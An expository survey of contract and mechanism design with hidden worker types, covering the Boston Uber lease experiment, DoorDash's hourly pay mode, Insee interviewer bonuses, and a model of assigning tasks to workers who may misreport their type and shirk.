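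But the result depends heavily on what counts as wealth. For a driver with only $500 to fall back on, the figure is just under 3, and for one with nothing it is about 1. Economists normally count a person's long-run income, which makes one week's fares a small gamble. The gamble may seem larger to a driver who has to pay the rent from this week's fares. Angrist and colleagues acknowledge that such commitments can make people avoid moderate risks, so ordinary caution may explain some of the refusals.

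They prefer an explanation based on *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose a driver is equally likely to earn $600 or $300 in fares next week, and can pay $100 for a lease that removes a 25 per cent fee. In the good week the lease saves $150 and leaves the driver $50 ahead. In the bad week it saves $75 and leaves them $25 behind. The average gain is $12.50, but a driver who gives losses more than twice the weight of gains will refuse the lease. On the published estimates, a weight of about 2 is enough to produce lease aversion of 1.4, and psychologists have found similar weights in other settings.

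This explanation requires drivers to compare the lease with what they would have earned under the fee. If they compared it with earning nothing, both weeks in the example would count as gains. The experiment did not test which comparison drivers made. Separately, New York's taxi regulator reported in 2015 that drivers found it stressful to start a shift "in the red" after paying for a lease.

Inattention looks less likely, since everybody who received a lease offer had already responded to one promotion. In a post for the London School of Economics, Caldwell adds that if a fixed share of drivers had ignored the messages, take-up would have fallen short by the same proportion for every offer, but the shortfall was greater for more expensive leases. If inattention is allowed to differ between drivers with short and long hours, an estimated 9 per cent of the short-hours group ignored the offers.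 Estimated lease aversion then falls to 1.27, and is uncertain enough that the data no longer clearly rule out 1, which would mean no aversion.

Unfamiliarity with leases does not seem to explain drivers' aversion to them either. In the working paper, drivers who received a second lease offer showed about as much aversion as the rest. But they had received only two offers, a month apart, and drivers who used leases for a year might learn to judge them better.

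### How a menu for fully rational drivers would misfire

Suppose half of a platform's drivers take in $300 a week in fares and the other half $600, and all pay a 25 per cent fee. The platform collects $75 from each driver in the first group and $150 from each in the second. With an elasticity of 1.2, removing the fee is worth $90 to each driver in the first group and $180 to each in the second.

If drivers are rational, the platform could add a lease at $175. Drivers with $600 of fares would gain $5 by taking it, and the others would keep paying the fee, so the menu is incentive compatible. The platform would earn $25 more from each driver who leased. Everybody would be at least as well off as before, because without the fee busy drivers would work extra hours, and the fares from those hours would exceed the cost of working them.

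Drivers with lease aversion of 1.4 treat the $175 lease as if it were $245 and refuse it. They all stay on the fee, so the platform earns no more than it did before adding the lease. To attract the busier group, it would have to charge less than $129 for the lease, which is at least $21 less than it already collects from each of them, so no lease price both attracts these drivers and increases the platform's earnings.

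In general, a platform that cares only about what it collects from drivers can profit from replacing a fee with a lease only if

1 + δt₀/(2(1 − t₀)) > κ,

where κ is the degree of lease aversion. The left side is the driver's gain from losing the fee, as a multiple of the fee itself. With a 25 per cent fee it is 1.2 at the lower of the two elasticity estimates and 1.3 at the higher, both below 1.4. With a 50 per cent fee and an elasticity of 1.2 it would be 1.6, so a lease could work.

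The Boston averages show the same problem. Active Uber drivers took in an average of $541 in weeks when they worked, so a 25 per cent fee cost them $135. Angrist and colleagues calculate that drivers should have been willing to pay up to $163 to avoid the fee, but that lease aversion reduced that maximum to $116.

Angrist and colleagues also use lease aversion to explain why a real lease failed. In 2016 Fasten, a small competitor in Boston, offered drivers a week without fees for $80, and few appear to have accepted. At a 15 per cent fee, the average Boston driver should be willing to pay up to $90 for a lease, but lease aversion lowers the limit to $64. However, Fasten's ordinary fee was a dollar a trip, which they put at about 10 per cent of fares. At 10 per cent, the formula gives a limit of about $58 even without lease aversion, so many drivers may have refused simply because $80 was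 too much.

Whether refusing a lease is a mistake depends on why drivers refuse. If the prospect of a losing week makes them miserable, refusing is the right choice given their preferences, and the designer's model has left out that distress. If they would be glad afterwards to have leased, a clearer calculator or a money-back guarantee might help. The designer can't tell which is true from drivers' choices alone. In either case, the designer needs to know how both lease aversion and fares vary across drivers, because a driver who refuses may have low fares or a strong dislike of leases.

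Lease aversion matters much more if drivers lose the choice. With it, 81 per cent of active Boston drivers would prefer a 25 per cent fee to a compulsory lease of $200 a week, compared with 70 per cent without it.

### DoorDash's hourly option

Since June 2023, the food-delivery company DoorDash has offered its drivers a menu of two pay schemes. *Earn per Offer* pays a stated amount for each order, and *Earn by Time* pays a guaranteed rate per hour. Drivers keep all tips under both schemes, and neither requires an upfront payment.

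The hourly rate covers only active time, which runs from accepting an order to dropping it off. In the example in DoorDash's *Earn by Time mode*, a driver on $14 an hour spends 30 minutes on a delivery, including five at the restaurant, and earns $7 plus the tip. Drivers earn nothing while waiting for an offer. Quartz pointed out at the launch that hourly mode is therefore, in effect, another way of paying per order. But it does pay drivers for delays during a delivery. If a slow kitchen adds half an hour, the driver in the example earns another $7, whereas per-offer mode would pay nothing extra.

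Drivers on hourly pay can refuse only one order an hour. A second refusal ends the hourly session, and they must then stop or switch to per-offer pay. An offer that times out counts as a refusal, but refusing an extra order during a delivery does not. Drivers who switch modes must wait at least an hour before switching back.

### Why the guarantee needs a limit on refusals

Pay varies a lot between delivery orders. *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025) describes how couriers on the major apps can see the tip and the platform's payment in advance and take the most attractive orders. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) notes that people in the business call this "cherry-picking".

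Suppose each delivery takes 25 minutes, and a driver who finishes or refuses an order gets another offer five minutes later. A third of orders carry a $9 tip, the rest carry none, and drivers can tell which are which. Per-offer pay is $3 an order. Hourly pay is $12 per active hour, or $5 an order. The table shows average results per hour logged on, including waiting time, for drivers who refuse only untipped orders.

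| Pay mode | Orders refused per hour | Deliveries per hour | Tipped deliveries per hour | Driver's pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per offer | 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | $12.00 |
| Per offer | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | $18.00 |
| Hourly | 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | $16.00 |
| Hourly | 1 | 1.83 | 0.94 | $17.67 |
| Hourly | 2 | 1.67 | 1.22 | $19.33 |
| Hourly | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | $21.00 |

Suppose a platform has two types of driver. Selective drivers are happy to study every offer and refuse the untipped ones. Steady drivers would rather take whatever comes, and have other uses for their time worth $15 an hour. Steady drivers would earn only $12 an hour under per-offer pay, so they stay away. If the platform also offers hourly pay that earns them $16, they drive, and mostly deliver orders that selective drivers don't want.

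If the hourly mode had no limit on refusals, selective drivers would switch to it and earn $21 instead of $18. They would deliver the same tipped orders, at $5 each instead of $3, and refuse the untipped ones. With one refusal an hour they can make only $17.67 in hourly mode, so they stay with per-offer pay. A limit of two would be too loose, because they could then make $19.33.

With only a guaranteed hourly rate, drivers could still choose which orders to accept. The limit on refusals helps to satisfy IC because a selective driver who takes the steady driver's pay must also do most of the steady driver's work. The one-hour wait before switching back serves the same purpose. Without it, a driver could switch to per-offer mode whenever a bad order appeared and return for the next good one.

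The rule is consistent with DoorDash's statement to a Minnesota task force in December 2023 that a driver is "NEVER required to accept an offer" (DoorDash, 2023). A driver who refuses too often loses the guarantee for a while but can still work for per-offer pay. But refusals lower the driver's acceptance rate, which DoorDash records.

Hourly pay also gives drivers a reason to work slowly. In the example, a steady driver gets $8 from an average delivery, $5 in pay and $3 in tips, and each extra minute on the delivery adds 20 cents. When offers arrive five minutes apart, the driver earns more by finishing quickly and taking the next order. When they arrive more than 15 minutes apart, the driver earns less than $12 per hour logged on, and dragging out each delivery pays better than waiting for another. DoorDash can take away access to the hourly mode for repeated lateness, and its terms allow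 it to withhold pay or close an account for abuse, such as delaying a pickup or lingering at a restaurant.

Platforms have other ways to get unpopular orders delivered. Instacart raises the pay for an order that nobody has accepted for a while. After British Columbia introduced minimum pay for couriers in 2024, Uber Eats stopped showing them tips in advance, which makes it harder for them to pick out the best orders. DoorDash shows per-offer drivers a guaranteed minimum before they accept, while its guide for hourly drivers, *DoorDash's Earn by Time Mode, Explained* (2024), lists the estimated mileage and the delivery deadline. If hourly drivers can't see tips, they have to guess them from the restaurant or the address, so the platform has less need to limit refusals.

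### Who gains from the hourly mode?

DoorDash stresses what drivers want. Its launch statement, *Delivering More Flexibility and Choice for Dashers* (2023), says the hourly mode is for people who put reliable earnings first. According to Restaurant Dive, a company vice-president said the mode responded to feedback from drivers who wanted more consistent pay. CNN reported that some drivers were fed up with orders that took longer than expected. DoorDash also says the mode spares drivers the stress of deciding which orders to take and gets customers their food faster. The last claim suggests what the company gains, since orders arrive sooner when fewer drivers refuse them.

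Some drivers think DoorDash offers hourly pay to get badly paid orders delivered cheaply. The Rideshare Guy, a site for gig drivers, reports that industry insiders see it as a way to dupe drivers into taking undesirable orders for a wage that doesn't cover wear on their cars. DoorDash confirms that hourly drivers don't get the priority access to high-paying orders that some per-offer drivers have, and it warns them that tips "may be less frequent".

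In the example, that warning could determine whether the hourly mode is worth choosing. A steady driver earns $16 an hour when a third of orders carry a tip, but only $13 when a sixth do, less than the $15 their time is worth elsewhere. The guarantee does not cover this risk. Before choosing, a driver can see the hourly rate but not the mix of orders DoorDash will decide to send.

Published pay figures are hard to compare because they count hours differently. DoorDash told the Minnesota task force that its average driver there earned $27 per hour on delivery, including tips. That figure excludes the time between orders. In a blog post, *DoorDash: Earn by Time*, one driver reported $29.55 per active hour over the four best weeks. In another post, *DoorDash: Timing, pay, and tip transparency*, the same driver calculated $9.16 per hour logged on over six weeks, though those hours included some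 errands and phone calls. These are one person's records, but they show how much hourly pay depends on whether unpaid waiting is counted.

No independent study appears to have measured how drivers choose between DoorDash's two modes or how each mode affects their earnings. The Boston experiment suggests that some drivers might accept lower average pay in return for more certainty. But the Boston drivers were avoiding an upfront payment, which DoorDash doesn't require, so DoorDash drivers may not be averse to the same degree.

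Comparing average earnings in the two modes would not show what the hourly mode does for the drivers who choose it, because different people choose each mode. In the example, per-offer drivers earn $18 an hour and hourly drivers earn $16, but a steady driver who moved to per-offer pay and kept accepting every offer would earn only $12. To measure the hourly mode's effect, researchers would need to offer it to some drivers at random, as Angrist and colleagues did with the lease.

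## French survey interviewers: measuring what hidden types cost

Insee, France's national statistics office, paid all its survey interviewers on the same terms, whereas the Boston drivers chose between two pay schemes. In 2003 Insee raised the rate for one survey. *The provision of wage incentives* (D'Haultfœuille and Février, 2020) uses that raise to estimate how much interviewers' costs differ and what the office lost by not using this information. Both authors worked in Insee's survey methods unit at the time of the raise.

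The study covers a survey of living conditions that Insee carried out each October. Insee gave each interviewer a list of households near home. The interviewer had to find each address, make contact with somebody there, often after several visits, and persuade them to answer questions for about an hour. Insee paid a small fee for every household on the list and a bonus for every completed interview.

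| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers | 379 | 478 | 453 |
| Households per interviewer | 17.3 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| Base fee per household | €4.70 | €4.60 | €4.60 |
| Bonus per interview | €20.30 | €20.20 | €22.90 |
| Response rate, all households | 78.5% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Response rate, families | 79.0% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

The 2003 survey was about education, so Insee sampled extra families, who are easier to find at home. To remove this effect, D'Haultfœuille and Février looked only at homes where a family had lived at the 1999 census.

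The raise can be used to measure interviewers' costs only if those costs stayed the same. Insee left the bonus unchanged in its two other regular surveys that October, and the response rate in its labour force survey hardly changed, so interviewing does not seem to have become harder in general. Interviewers' lists of households were much longer in 2003, but ten extra households were associated with a response rate only about one percentage point higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2003 questionnaire was also slightly longer. If that made each interview more of a burden, part of the raise compensated for it, and interviewers respond to pay more strongly than the estimates suggest.

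### How a raise reveals types

In the model, an interviewer chooses y, the probability of completing an interview with each household on the list. Reaching that probability costs θC(y) per household, where θ is the interviewer's type. A high θ may mean that the interviewer finds the work hard or that people in the area are seldom at home. With a base fee w and a bonus δ, the interviewer chooses y to maximise

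w + δy − θC(y),

which gives the first-order condition

δ = θC′(y).

At a bonus of €20.20, each extra percentage point in the response rate earns the interviewer an average of 20.2 cents per household. The interviewer keeps trying until another point would take time and effort that they value at that amount.

Insee observes only the number of completed interviews, not y, and luck affects that number a lot when the list is short. An interviewer with an 80 per cent chance of getting an interview at each of eight homes completes all eight 17 per cent of the time, and five or fewer 20 per cent of the time. D’Haultfœuille and Février therefore first estimated how y varied across interviewers, assuming that households respond independently.

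Data from a single bonus can't separate differences between interviewers from the shape of the cost function. If some interviewers reach 90 per cent and others 70 per cent, their costs may differ greatly, or marginal cost may rise so slowly that small differences in θ produce the gap. D'Haultfœuille and Février prove that any rising marginal cost curve can fit the data from one bonus, given a suitable distribution of types.

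A second bonus rules most of these curves out. Interviewers with a lower θ always choose a higher y, so the raise doesn't change their ranking. The study compares 374 people who worked on the 2003 survey and at least one of the earlier ones, so that the types are the same under both bonuses. An interviewer in the same place in both rankings then has the same θ. If this person reaches y₁ at the old bonus and y₂ at the new one,

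20.2/C′(y₁) = θ = 22.9/C′(y₂), so C′(y₂) = 1.134 × C′(y₁).

Suppose interviewers who reached 80 per cent at the old bonus now reach 83 per cent. Marginal cost is then 13.4 per cent higher at 83 per cent than at 80. Interviewers who already reached 83 per cent at the old bonus faced the same bonus as those at 80, so their θ must be 12 per cent lower. If they now reach 86 per cent, marginal cost rises by another 13.4 per cent between 83 and 86. The table continues this chain, using the model that D'Haultfœuille and Février eventually fitted and setting θ to 1 for an interviewer who reached 80 per cent at the old bonus.

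| Response rate at the old bonus | Response rate at the new bonus | θ | Share of interviewers with a lower θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 80% | 1.13 | 66% |
| 80% | 83% | 1.00 | 56% |
| 83% | 86% | 0.88 | 45% |
| 86% | 89% | 0.78 | 35% |

### From bounds to a full model

The chain gives marginal cost at 80 and 83 per cent but not in between, where it might rise steadily or stay almost flat and then jump. The data imply only that marginal cost at 81 per cent lies between the two known values. Similarly, the share of interviewers with a θ below 0.95 must be between 45 and 56 per cent. A third bonus of a different size would add new points inside these gaps.

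D'Haultfœuille and Février estimated 14 points, so their bounds are fairly close together except at the extremes. Bounds are enough for some purposes. *Data Driven Contract Design* (2024) shows that a few observed pairs of contract and response limit the possible costs of effort, and that in some cases a principal can use these limits to find a new contract that is sure to do better than any it has used.

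Calculating the best contract for Insee takes more than bounds, because the answer depends on how steeply marginal cost rises at every point. D’Haultfœuille and Février therefore tried three standard formulas for the distribution of types and three for marginal cost, and kept the ones that came closest to the estimated points. They chose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve, and

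C′(y) = 11.14 × [−ln(1 − y)]^1.25.

For an interviewer with a θ of 1, raising the response rate by one percentage point costs about 7 cents per household when the rate is 50 per cent, 20 cents at 80 per cent and 32 cents at 90 per cent. About two-thirds of interviewers have a θ within a factor of 1.6 of the median.

*A structural analysis of simple contracts* (2023) reports that its welfare estimates were sensitive to the assumed form of the cost function.

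The last missing number is what an interview is worth to Insee, which doesn't sell them. D’Haultfœuille and Février assume that Insee set the bonus at the level that was best for it, given that it would pay everyone the same base fee and the same bonus. Raising the bonus by €1 costs €1 on every interview that interviewers would have completed anyway, and gains the value of an interview less the bonus on each additional one. At the best bonus the two balance, so

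value of an interview = bonus + (average response rate ÷ rise in that rate per extra euro).

In 2003 the average rate was 83 per cent, and the estimates imply that another euro would have raised it by about 0.94 percentage points. The value is therefore 22.9 + 83/0.94, or about €111, compared with €89 for the earlier surveys. D'Haultfœuille and Février attribute the increase to a public debate in France about families, schooling and inequality.

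### What Insee lost

The table shows what Insee would have gained on average from each household on the 2003 lists, after paying the interviewer.

| What Insee knows and how it pays | Surplus per household | Share of full-information surplus | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every type, best contract | €103.04 | 100% | 99% |
| Doesn't know types, best contract | €80.86 | 78% | 93% |
| Doesn't know types, base fee and bonus | €68.30 | 66% | 83% |

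Insee loses 22 per cent of the full-information surplus because interviewers' types are hidden. Simple pay then loses up to 16 per cent of the remainder, which would leave Insee with about 66 per cent of the full-information surplus (0.78 × 0.84). Of the total loss of €34.74 per household, €22.18 comes from hidden types and €12.56 from simple pay. D'Haultfœuille and Février put the split at 65 to 35.

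Simple pay falls short because Insee can't pay more for the hardest interviews without also paying more for the easy ones. An extra interview is worth €111 to the office, but interviewers stop when another one would cost them more than €22.90. The best contract pays little for the first interviews and much more for the last. On the fitted estimates, it would pay an interviewer about €11 for an extra interview at a response rate near 40 per cent, €42 near 87 per cent and €69 near 99 per cent. Insee's total pay per household would fall from about €24 to €22 and the response rate would rise by ten percentage points, but only about 4 per cent of interviewers would be better off.

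Hidden effort adds almost nothing to the loss. If Insee could pay for the probability y and not only for completed interviews, its surplus would rise by only 0.0037 per cent. Interviewers in the model care only about their average pay, so chance variation in the number of completed interviews doesn't matter to them. Payments that depend on that number can therefore give them nearly the same incentives as payments that depend on y.

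But the full-information surplus of €103 looks too high. At the present bonus, interviewers stop where another percentage point costs them 22.9 cents, and every point after that costs more, so going from 83 to 99 per cent must cost at least €3.66 per household. Even if the first 83 points cost nothing, Insee's surplus could be no more than 0.99 × 110.80 − 3.66 − 4.60, or about €101. If the cost of all 99 points is calculated from the published estimates, the surplus is about €93. The best contract would then yield 87 per cent of the benchmark and the actual one 73 per cent, with hidden types and simple pay each causing about half the loss. The 16 per cent figure doesn't change, because it compares two contracts that Insee could use without knowing types.

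Insee knew some of what the model treats as hidden, since it had records of where its interviewers worked and how much experience they had, which was about ten years on average. D'Haultfœuille and Février calculate that the best bonuses based on this information would range from €20.20 for interviewers with more than 15 years' experience outside the large towns to €25.50 for those with less than five years' experience in them. Varying the bonus this way would raise the surplus by only 0.15 per cent, because experience and area explain little of the variation in θ. Strong unions also opposed paying interviewers differently.

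### Other estimates of what simple pay loses

Ferrall and Shearer (1999), in *Incentives and Transactions Costs Within the Firm*, found a much larger loss at a copper mine that paid teams a production bonus. Incomplete information and the simple form of the bonus each accounted for half of the shortfall from full-information profit. D'Haultfœuille and Février put the loss from incomplete information at 33 per cent of full-information profit, so the best contract possible without full information would have earned about 67 per cent, while the actual bonus earned about a third. The miners disliked risk, so a good contract had to insure them against bad luck as well as motivate them, and the bonus did both poorly.

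The smallest estimate comes from *The Limited Gains From Complex Tariffs* (Miravete, 2007), which studied customers of early mobile phone companies in the United States. A company that charged everyone the same monthly fee and price per minute, the closest equivalent to Insee's base fee and bonus, made only about 3 per cent less profit than it would have made with the best possible tariff. A company that charged a price per minute with no monthly fee made between 6 and 9 per cent less. Most customers in these markets were light users, so there was less to gain from offering different terms to different people.

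Theorists have studied how much of the best contract's gain simple contracts can guarantee. In 2003 William Rogerson considered a buyer who can observe neither a supplier's natural cost nor its effort to reduce that cost. The buyer offers a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement of costs. Low-cost suppliers take the fixed price and work to cut their costs, since they keep the savings, while the others take reimbursement and make no effort. If all natural costs in a range are equally likely, this menu achieves at least three-quarters of what the best contract would gain over reimbursing everyone.

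Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, showed that Rogerson's menu can do far worse when most suppliers have high costs. In one of their cases, where costs vary widely and only one supplier in 16 has costs in the lower half of the range, the menu achieves 19 per cent of the possible gain. A fixed price low enough to save money on the low-cost suppliers attracts few of the others, and a higher price overpays the low-cost suppliers. Chu and Sappington replace the fixed price with a lump sum plus reimbursement of a set share of costs, which raises the figure to 80 per cent. They prove that this menu always achieves more than 73 per cent for the family of distributions they study.

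Both of these menus let suppliers sort themselves between two options. Insee gave everyone the same terms and still got 84 per cent of what the best contract would have earned. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain how. In its model, a principal knows the distribution of types and pays every worker the same share of output. This contract comes close to the best one if there is enough uncertainty about types. If the principal almost knows the type, it can do badly, and the worst-case loss grows with the number of effort levels the worker can choose from.

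Only uncertainty about the workers worth employing matters. Suppose costs range from 1 to 100, but only workers with a cost very close to 1 can produce more than their effort costs. The principal then effectively knows the type of anyone who will do the work, however wide the full range is. Alon and colleagues don't offer their guarantees as forecasts for a particular employer. Linear pay can also be defended as protection for a principal who doesn't know the distribution, but it is reasonable to assume that Insee knew it from long experience.

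### Would the result hold elsewhere?

The estimate that an interview is worth €111 depends on assuming that Insee chose its bonus well, so the study can't show that the bonus was too high or too low. An interview may be worth more than €111 if budgets or union pressure kept the bonus down, or less if the longer questionnaire hid part of the response to pay. With the fitted costs and a value of only €60 per interview, Insee would earn about a quarter less from the 2003 bonus than from the best contract.

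Paarsch and Shearer (2007), in *The Response to Incentives and Contractual Efficiency*, used an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia to avoid assuming that the firm maximised its profit. The firm raised the payment per tree by between 8 and 20 per cent on a randomly chosen half of each of three sites. Output rose by about 0.39 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the payment, which let Paarsch and Shearer estimate the 21 planters' costs. They found that adding the best base wage to the payment per tree would barely change the firm's profit.

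If the firm knew each planter's ability, it could earn about 45 per cent more by setting individual base wages that left the planters no surplus. The existing contract therefore earned about 69 per cent of the full-information profit, close to the published figure for Insee. But if the firm had to leave each planter as well off as before, the gain would be only 14 per cent. Most of the 45 per cent would come from the planters' surplus rather than from extra work.

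The French estimates also extrapolate well beyond Insee's data. The average response rate among families never exceeded 83 per cent, but the better contracts are predicted to raise it to 93 or 99 per cent. Between 7 and 10 per cent of the households that interviewers reached in these surveys refused to take part. To reach 99 per cent, interviewers would have to persuade most of these households, which may be harder than the cost formula implies. If so, the gains from both the best contract and full information would be smaller than estimated.

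Attitudes to risk could change the results in either direction. Interviewers who dislike uncertain pay would want compensation for a contract that makes so much depend on the last few interviews, and this would reduce the contract's advantage over simple pay. But as at the copper mine, a more complicated contract might protect them from bad luck better than a flat bonus. Interviewing was usually not the household's main source of income, so Insee's interviewers may have worried less about a bad month than people who live on their bonus.

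The workforce was also unusually stable. D'Haultfœuille and Février found no sign that the higher bonus attracted better interviewers, probably because Insee draws on the same pool for all its surveys. On a platform that anyone can join, new terms could change the mix of types, and estimates based on the old workforce would no longer apply.

Finally, the model includes only one task, completing interviews, and leaves out how well interviewers do it. An interviewer who could earn €69 for one more interview would have a strong reason to rush the questions or pressure a reluctant household. Workers at the tree-planting firm are similarly tempted to plant trees badly, so foremen inspect the work, and planters have to replant poor trees at their own expense.

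## Assigning tasks when both skill and effort are hidden

In the French study, interviewers differed in a single number, θ, and Insee lost almost nothing by not seeing how hard they tried. Many workers differ both in how likely they are to succeed if they try and in how burdensome they find the effort. A platform that can't see either trait or the worker's effort faces a new kind of deception, in which a worker misreports their type, takes the task and then does nothing.

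*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a platform with one task and several workers. Each worker privately knows their own success probability p and effort cost c, and reports these to the platform as their type. The platform then picks at most one worker and promises them a payment α for success. That worker decides whether to make an effort, and without effort the task fails. Suppose a success is worth $1 to the platform, and the platform pays nothing for a failure.

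### Lying and then shirking

A worker who tries expects to gain αp − c, and one who doesn't try gains nothing. Someone who gets the task by lying therefore expects to gain the larger of αp − c and zero.

Suppose type A workers succeed 80 per cent of the time at a cost of 20 cents, and type B workers succeed half the time at a cost of 30 cents. A worker who reports A gets either 25 or 75 cents for success, with equal probability, depending on what a second worker reports. A type B worker who claimed to be type A and always had to work would lose 17.5 cents at the lower payment and gain 7.5 cents at the higher one, an average loss of 5 cents. But the worker can choose to work only when the payment is high, in which case the lie brings an average gain of 3.75 cents.

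The platform can remove this temptation by paying anyone who reports type A a flat 50 cents. A type A worker still expects to gain 20 cents, and the platform pays the same on average. A type B worker would lose 5 cents by working for 50 cents, and so has no reason to lie. Bollini and colleagues prove that whenever there is one task, the platform loses nothing by making each worker's payment depend only on that worker's own report.

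### The critical value

Effort is worthwhile when αp is at least c, so the lowest payment for success that makes a worker try is

v = c/p.

Bollini and colleagues call this the worker's *critical value*. It is 25 cents for an A and 60 cents for a B.

Let x(θ) be the probability that a worker who reports θ gets the task, and α(θ) the payment for success. A worker of type θ reports honestly if, for every other type θ′,

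x(θ)·(α(θ)p − c) ≥ x(θ′)·(α(θ′)p − c),

where p and c belong to the true type. The option of shirking adds nothing here, because IR already guarantees an honest worker at least zero. Dividing both sides by p gives

x(θ)·(α(θ) − v) ≥ x(θ′)·(α(θ′) − v).

The two hidden numbers now appear only through their ratio. The condition has the same form as in the two-job example, except that the chance of getting the task replaces the size of the job. Adding the conditions for two types again gives a monotonicity requirement, which is that a worker with a lower critical value must get the task at least as often as a worker with a higher one.

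One worker succeeds 80 per cent of the time at a cost of 20 cents, and another succeeds 40 per cent of the time at a cost of 10 cents. Both will work for the same payments, but the first is worth twice as much to the platform.

### One worker, two types

Suppose the platform has only one worker, who is equally likely to be an A or a B.

| Payment for success | Who works | Profit from an A | Profit from a B | Average profit |
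|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | A only | $0.60 | $0 | $0.30 |
| $0.60 | Both | $0.32 | $0.20 | $0.26 |
| $0.25 to A, $0.60 to B (full information) | Both | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The platform should pay 25 cents and not hire the Bs. It can't shrink the task to make it less attractive to the As, but it could give the task to a worker who claims to be a B only half the time. This would earn the platform 28 cents, which is midway between the first two rows, so it can't earn more than the better of them.

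The platform can reach the same decision by calculating a *virtual utility* for each type, which is the type's full-information profit minus a charge for rent. An A's is 60 cents. Employing a B brings in 20 cents but raises the payment for each success by an A by 35 cents, which costs 28 cents per A. If a share a of workers are As, a B's virtual utility in cents is therefore

20 − 28a/(1 − a).

With equal shares of As and Bs, this is −8 cents, so the platform excludes the Bs. If the share of As is below 5/12 (about 42 per cent), it is positive, and the platform should pay 60 cents and employ everybody.

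Neither kind of hidden information would cost the platform anything by itself in this example. If the platform saw types but not effort, it would pay an A 25 cents for success and a B 60 cents. These payments average 20 and 30 cents, which exactly covers the cost of each type's effort. If it saw effort but not types, it could pay anyone who tried about 13 cents for a success and 47 cents for a failure. As fail less often than Bs, so As would average 20 cents and Bs 30 cents. Both types would just break even, and the platform would earn the full 40 cents. But if effort were hidden too, workers of both types would do nothing and collect the 47 cents for failing.

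### Choosing between workers

With several workers, the platform should give the task to the one with the highest positive virtual utility, after ironing where necessary, and to nobody if none is positive. For a general list of types in order of critical value, a type's virtual utility is

φ(θ) = p − c − (v − v₋)·S/μ(θ),

where v₋ is the next lower critical value, μ(θ) is the probability of type θ, and S is the sum of μ × p over all types earlier in the order.

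Suppose there are two workers, each with a one in four chance of being an A. The virtual utility is 60 cents for an A and about 10.7 cents for a B, so an A gets the task ahead of a B. The platform breaks ties in favour of worker 1. The table shows two ways to set the payments.

| Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Who gets the task | Payment based on own report | Payment based on the other's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
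| A | A | Worker 1 | 51.25 cents | 25 cents |
| A | B | Worker 1 | 51.25 cents | 60 cents |
| B | A | Worker 2 | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| B | B | Worker 1 | 60 cents | 60 cents |

The first set of payments satisfies only Bayesian IC. If worker 1 were an A and learned that worker 2 was a B, worker 1 would claim to be a B too and collect 60 cents.

In the second set, a worker gets the highest critical value they could have reported and still won the task, given the other worker's report. Their report affects whether they get the task but not what it pays, as in a second-price auction. If a B claimed to be an A, they could win the task over an actual A, but only for 25 cents, which isn't worth working for. Honesty is therefore best whatever the other worker reports, so this version satisfies dominant-strategy IC.

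When worker 1 is an A, worker 2 is an A a quarter of the time and a B the rest, so the payment averages 51.25 cents under both versions. The platform earns 32.25 cents either way, compared with 37.5 cents with full information. Bollini and colleagues prove that the platform always earns the same under both versions, so it doesn't need to rely on workers having correct beliefs about each other.

The rule is also quick to apply. With ten workers and five possible types each, the platform calculates 50 virtual utilities without listing the 9.8 million combinations of reports.

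The ratio c/p determines what workers do, but the platform also cares about p, which can create conflicts that ironing has to resolve. Suppose a worker is equally likely to be a beginner, who succeeds 20 per cent of the time at no cost, or an expert, who succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 18 cents. Their virtual utilities are 20 and 68 cents. If a second worker is worth 50 cents, the platform would like to give the first worker the task only if they are an expert. It can't, because a beginner will accept any payment that an expert accepts. Ironing gives both types the average virtual utility of 44 cents, which is less than 50, so the second worker gets the task.

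### How bad can the loss be?

Bollini and colleagues prove that with N workers and K possible types for each, the best mechanism earns at least 1/(NK) of the full-information profit. For each combination of worker and type, the platform can multiply the type's probability by p − c. If it picks the combination with the largest product and offers that worker the task at that type's critical value, it earns at least that product. The full-information profit is at most the sum of all NK products, and therefore at most NK times the largest.

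With one worker and two types, the platform is guaranteed at least half of the possible earnings. In the example with equal shares of A and B, it earned 30 of a possible 40 cents, or three-quarters.

Bollini and colleagues also construct cases in which the platform earns at most 8/(NK) of the benchmark, so the guarantee cannot be improved much. Their construction with one worker and four types is equivalent to the following pool of 14 workers, each with a separate task.

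| Number of workers | Chance of success | Cost of effort | Total profit with full information | Total profit if the platform pays everyone this type's critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/7 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | $0.875 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

With full information the platform earns $2.50. Without it, each rise in the payment attracts more workers but halves the profit on each success, so the platform earns $1 at every level. Adding more types in the same pattern increases the loss, and with 19 types the platform earns only a tenth of what it would with full information. But the most common type would then have to outnumber the rarest reliable one by about 262,000 to one and yield a profit of less than a thousandth of a cent per task. A real workforce is unlikely to look like this, so the bound is a poor guide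 to what a typical platform loses.

The loss can also grow with the number of workers. In the general construction, each of the N workers has a 1 in 2N chance of being one of the reliable types. A platform that sees types can look for a reliable worker among all N, while a platform that doesn't see them earns no more than it would from a single unreliable worker.

### Two tasks and no best mechanism

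Suppose the platform has several tasks and each worker can do at most one. Each type now has a critical value for every task, and the order of types by critical value can differ between tasks. For example, one type may need less pay to label images, while another may need less to translate text. Since types no longer have a single order, the platform can't compare each type only with the next one.

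Bollini and colleagues also found that there may be no best mechanism. Their example has two workers and two tasks worth $1 each. Each worker has a 99 per cent chance of being a specialist and a 1 per cent chance of being a novice.

| Type | Task 1: chance of success | Task 1: cost | Task 2: chance of success | Task 2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100% | $0.25 | 0% | $1.00 |
| Novice | 10% | $0.01 | 10% | $0.20 |

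Task 2 isn't worth doing for its own sake. A novice who tries it creates 10 cents of value on average at a cost of 20 cents.

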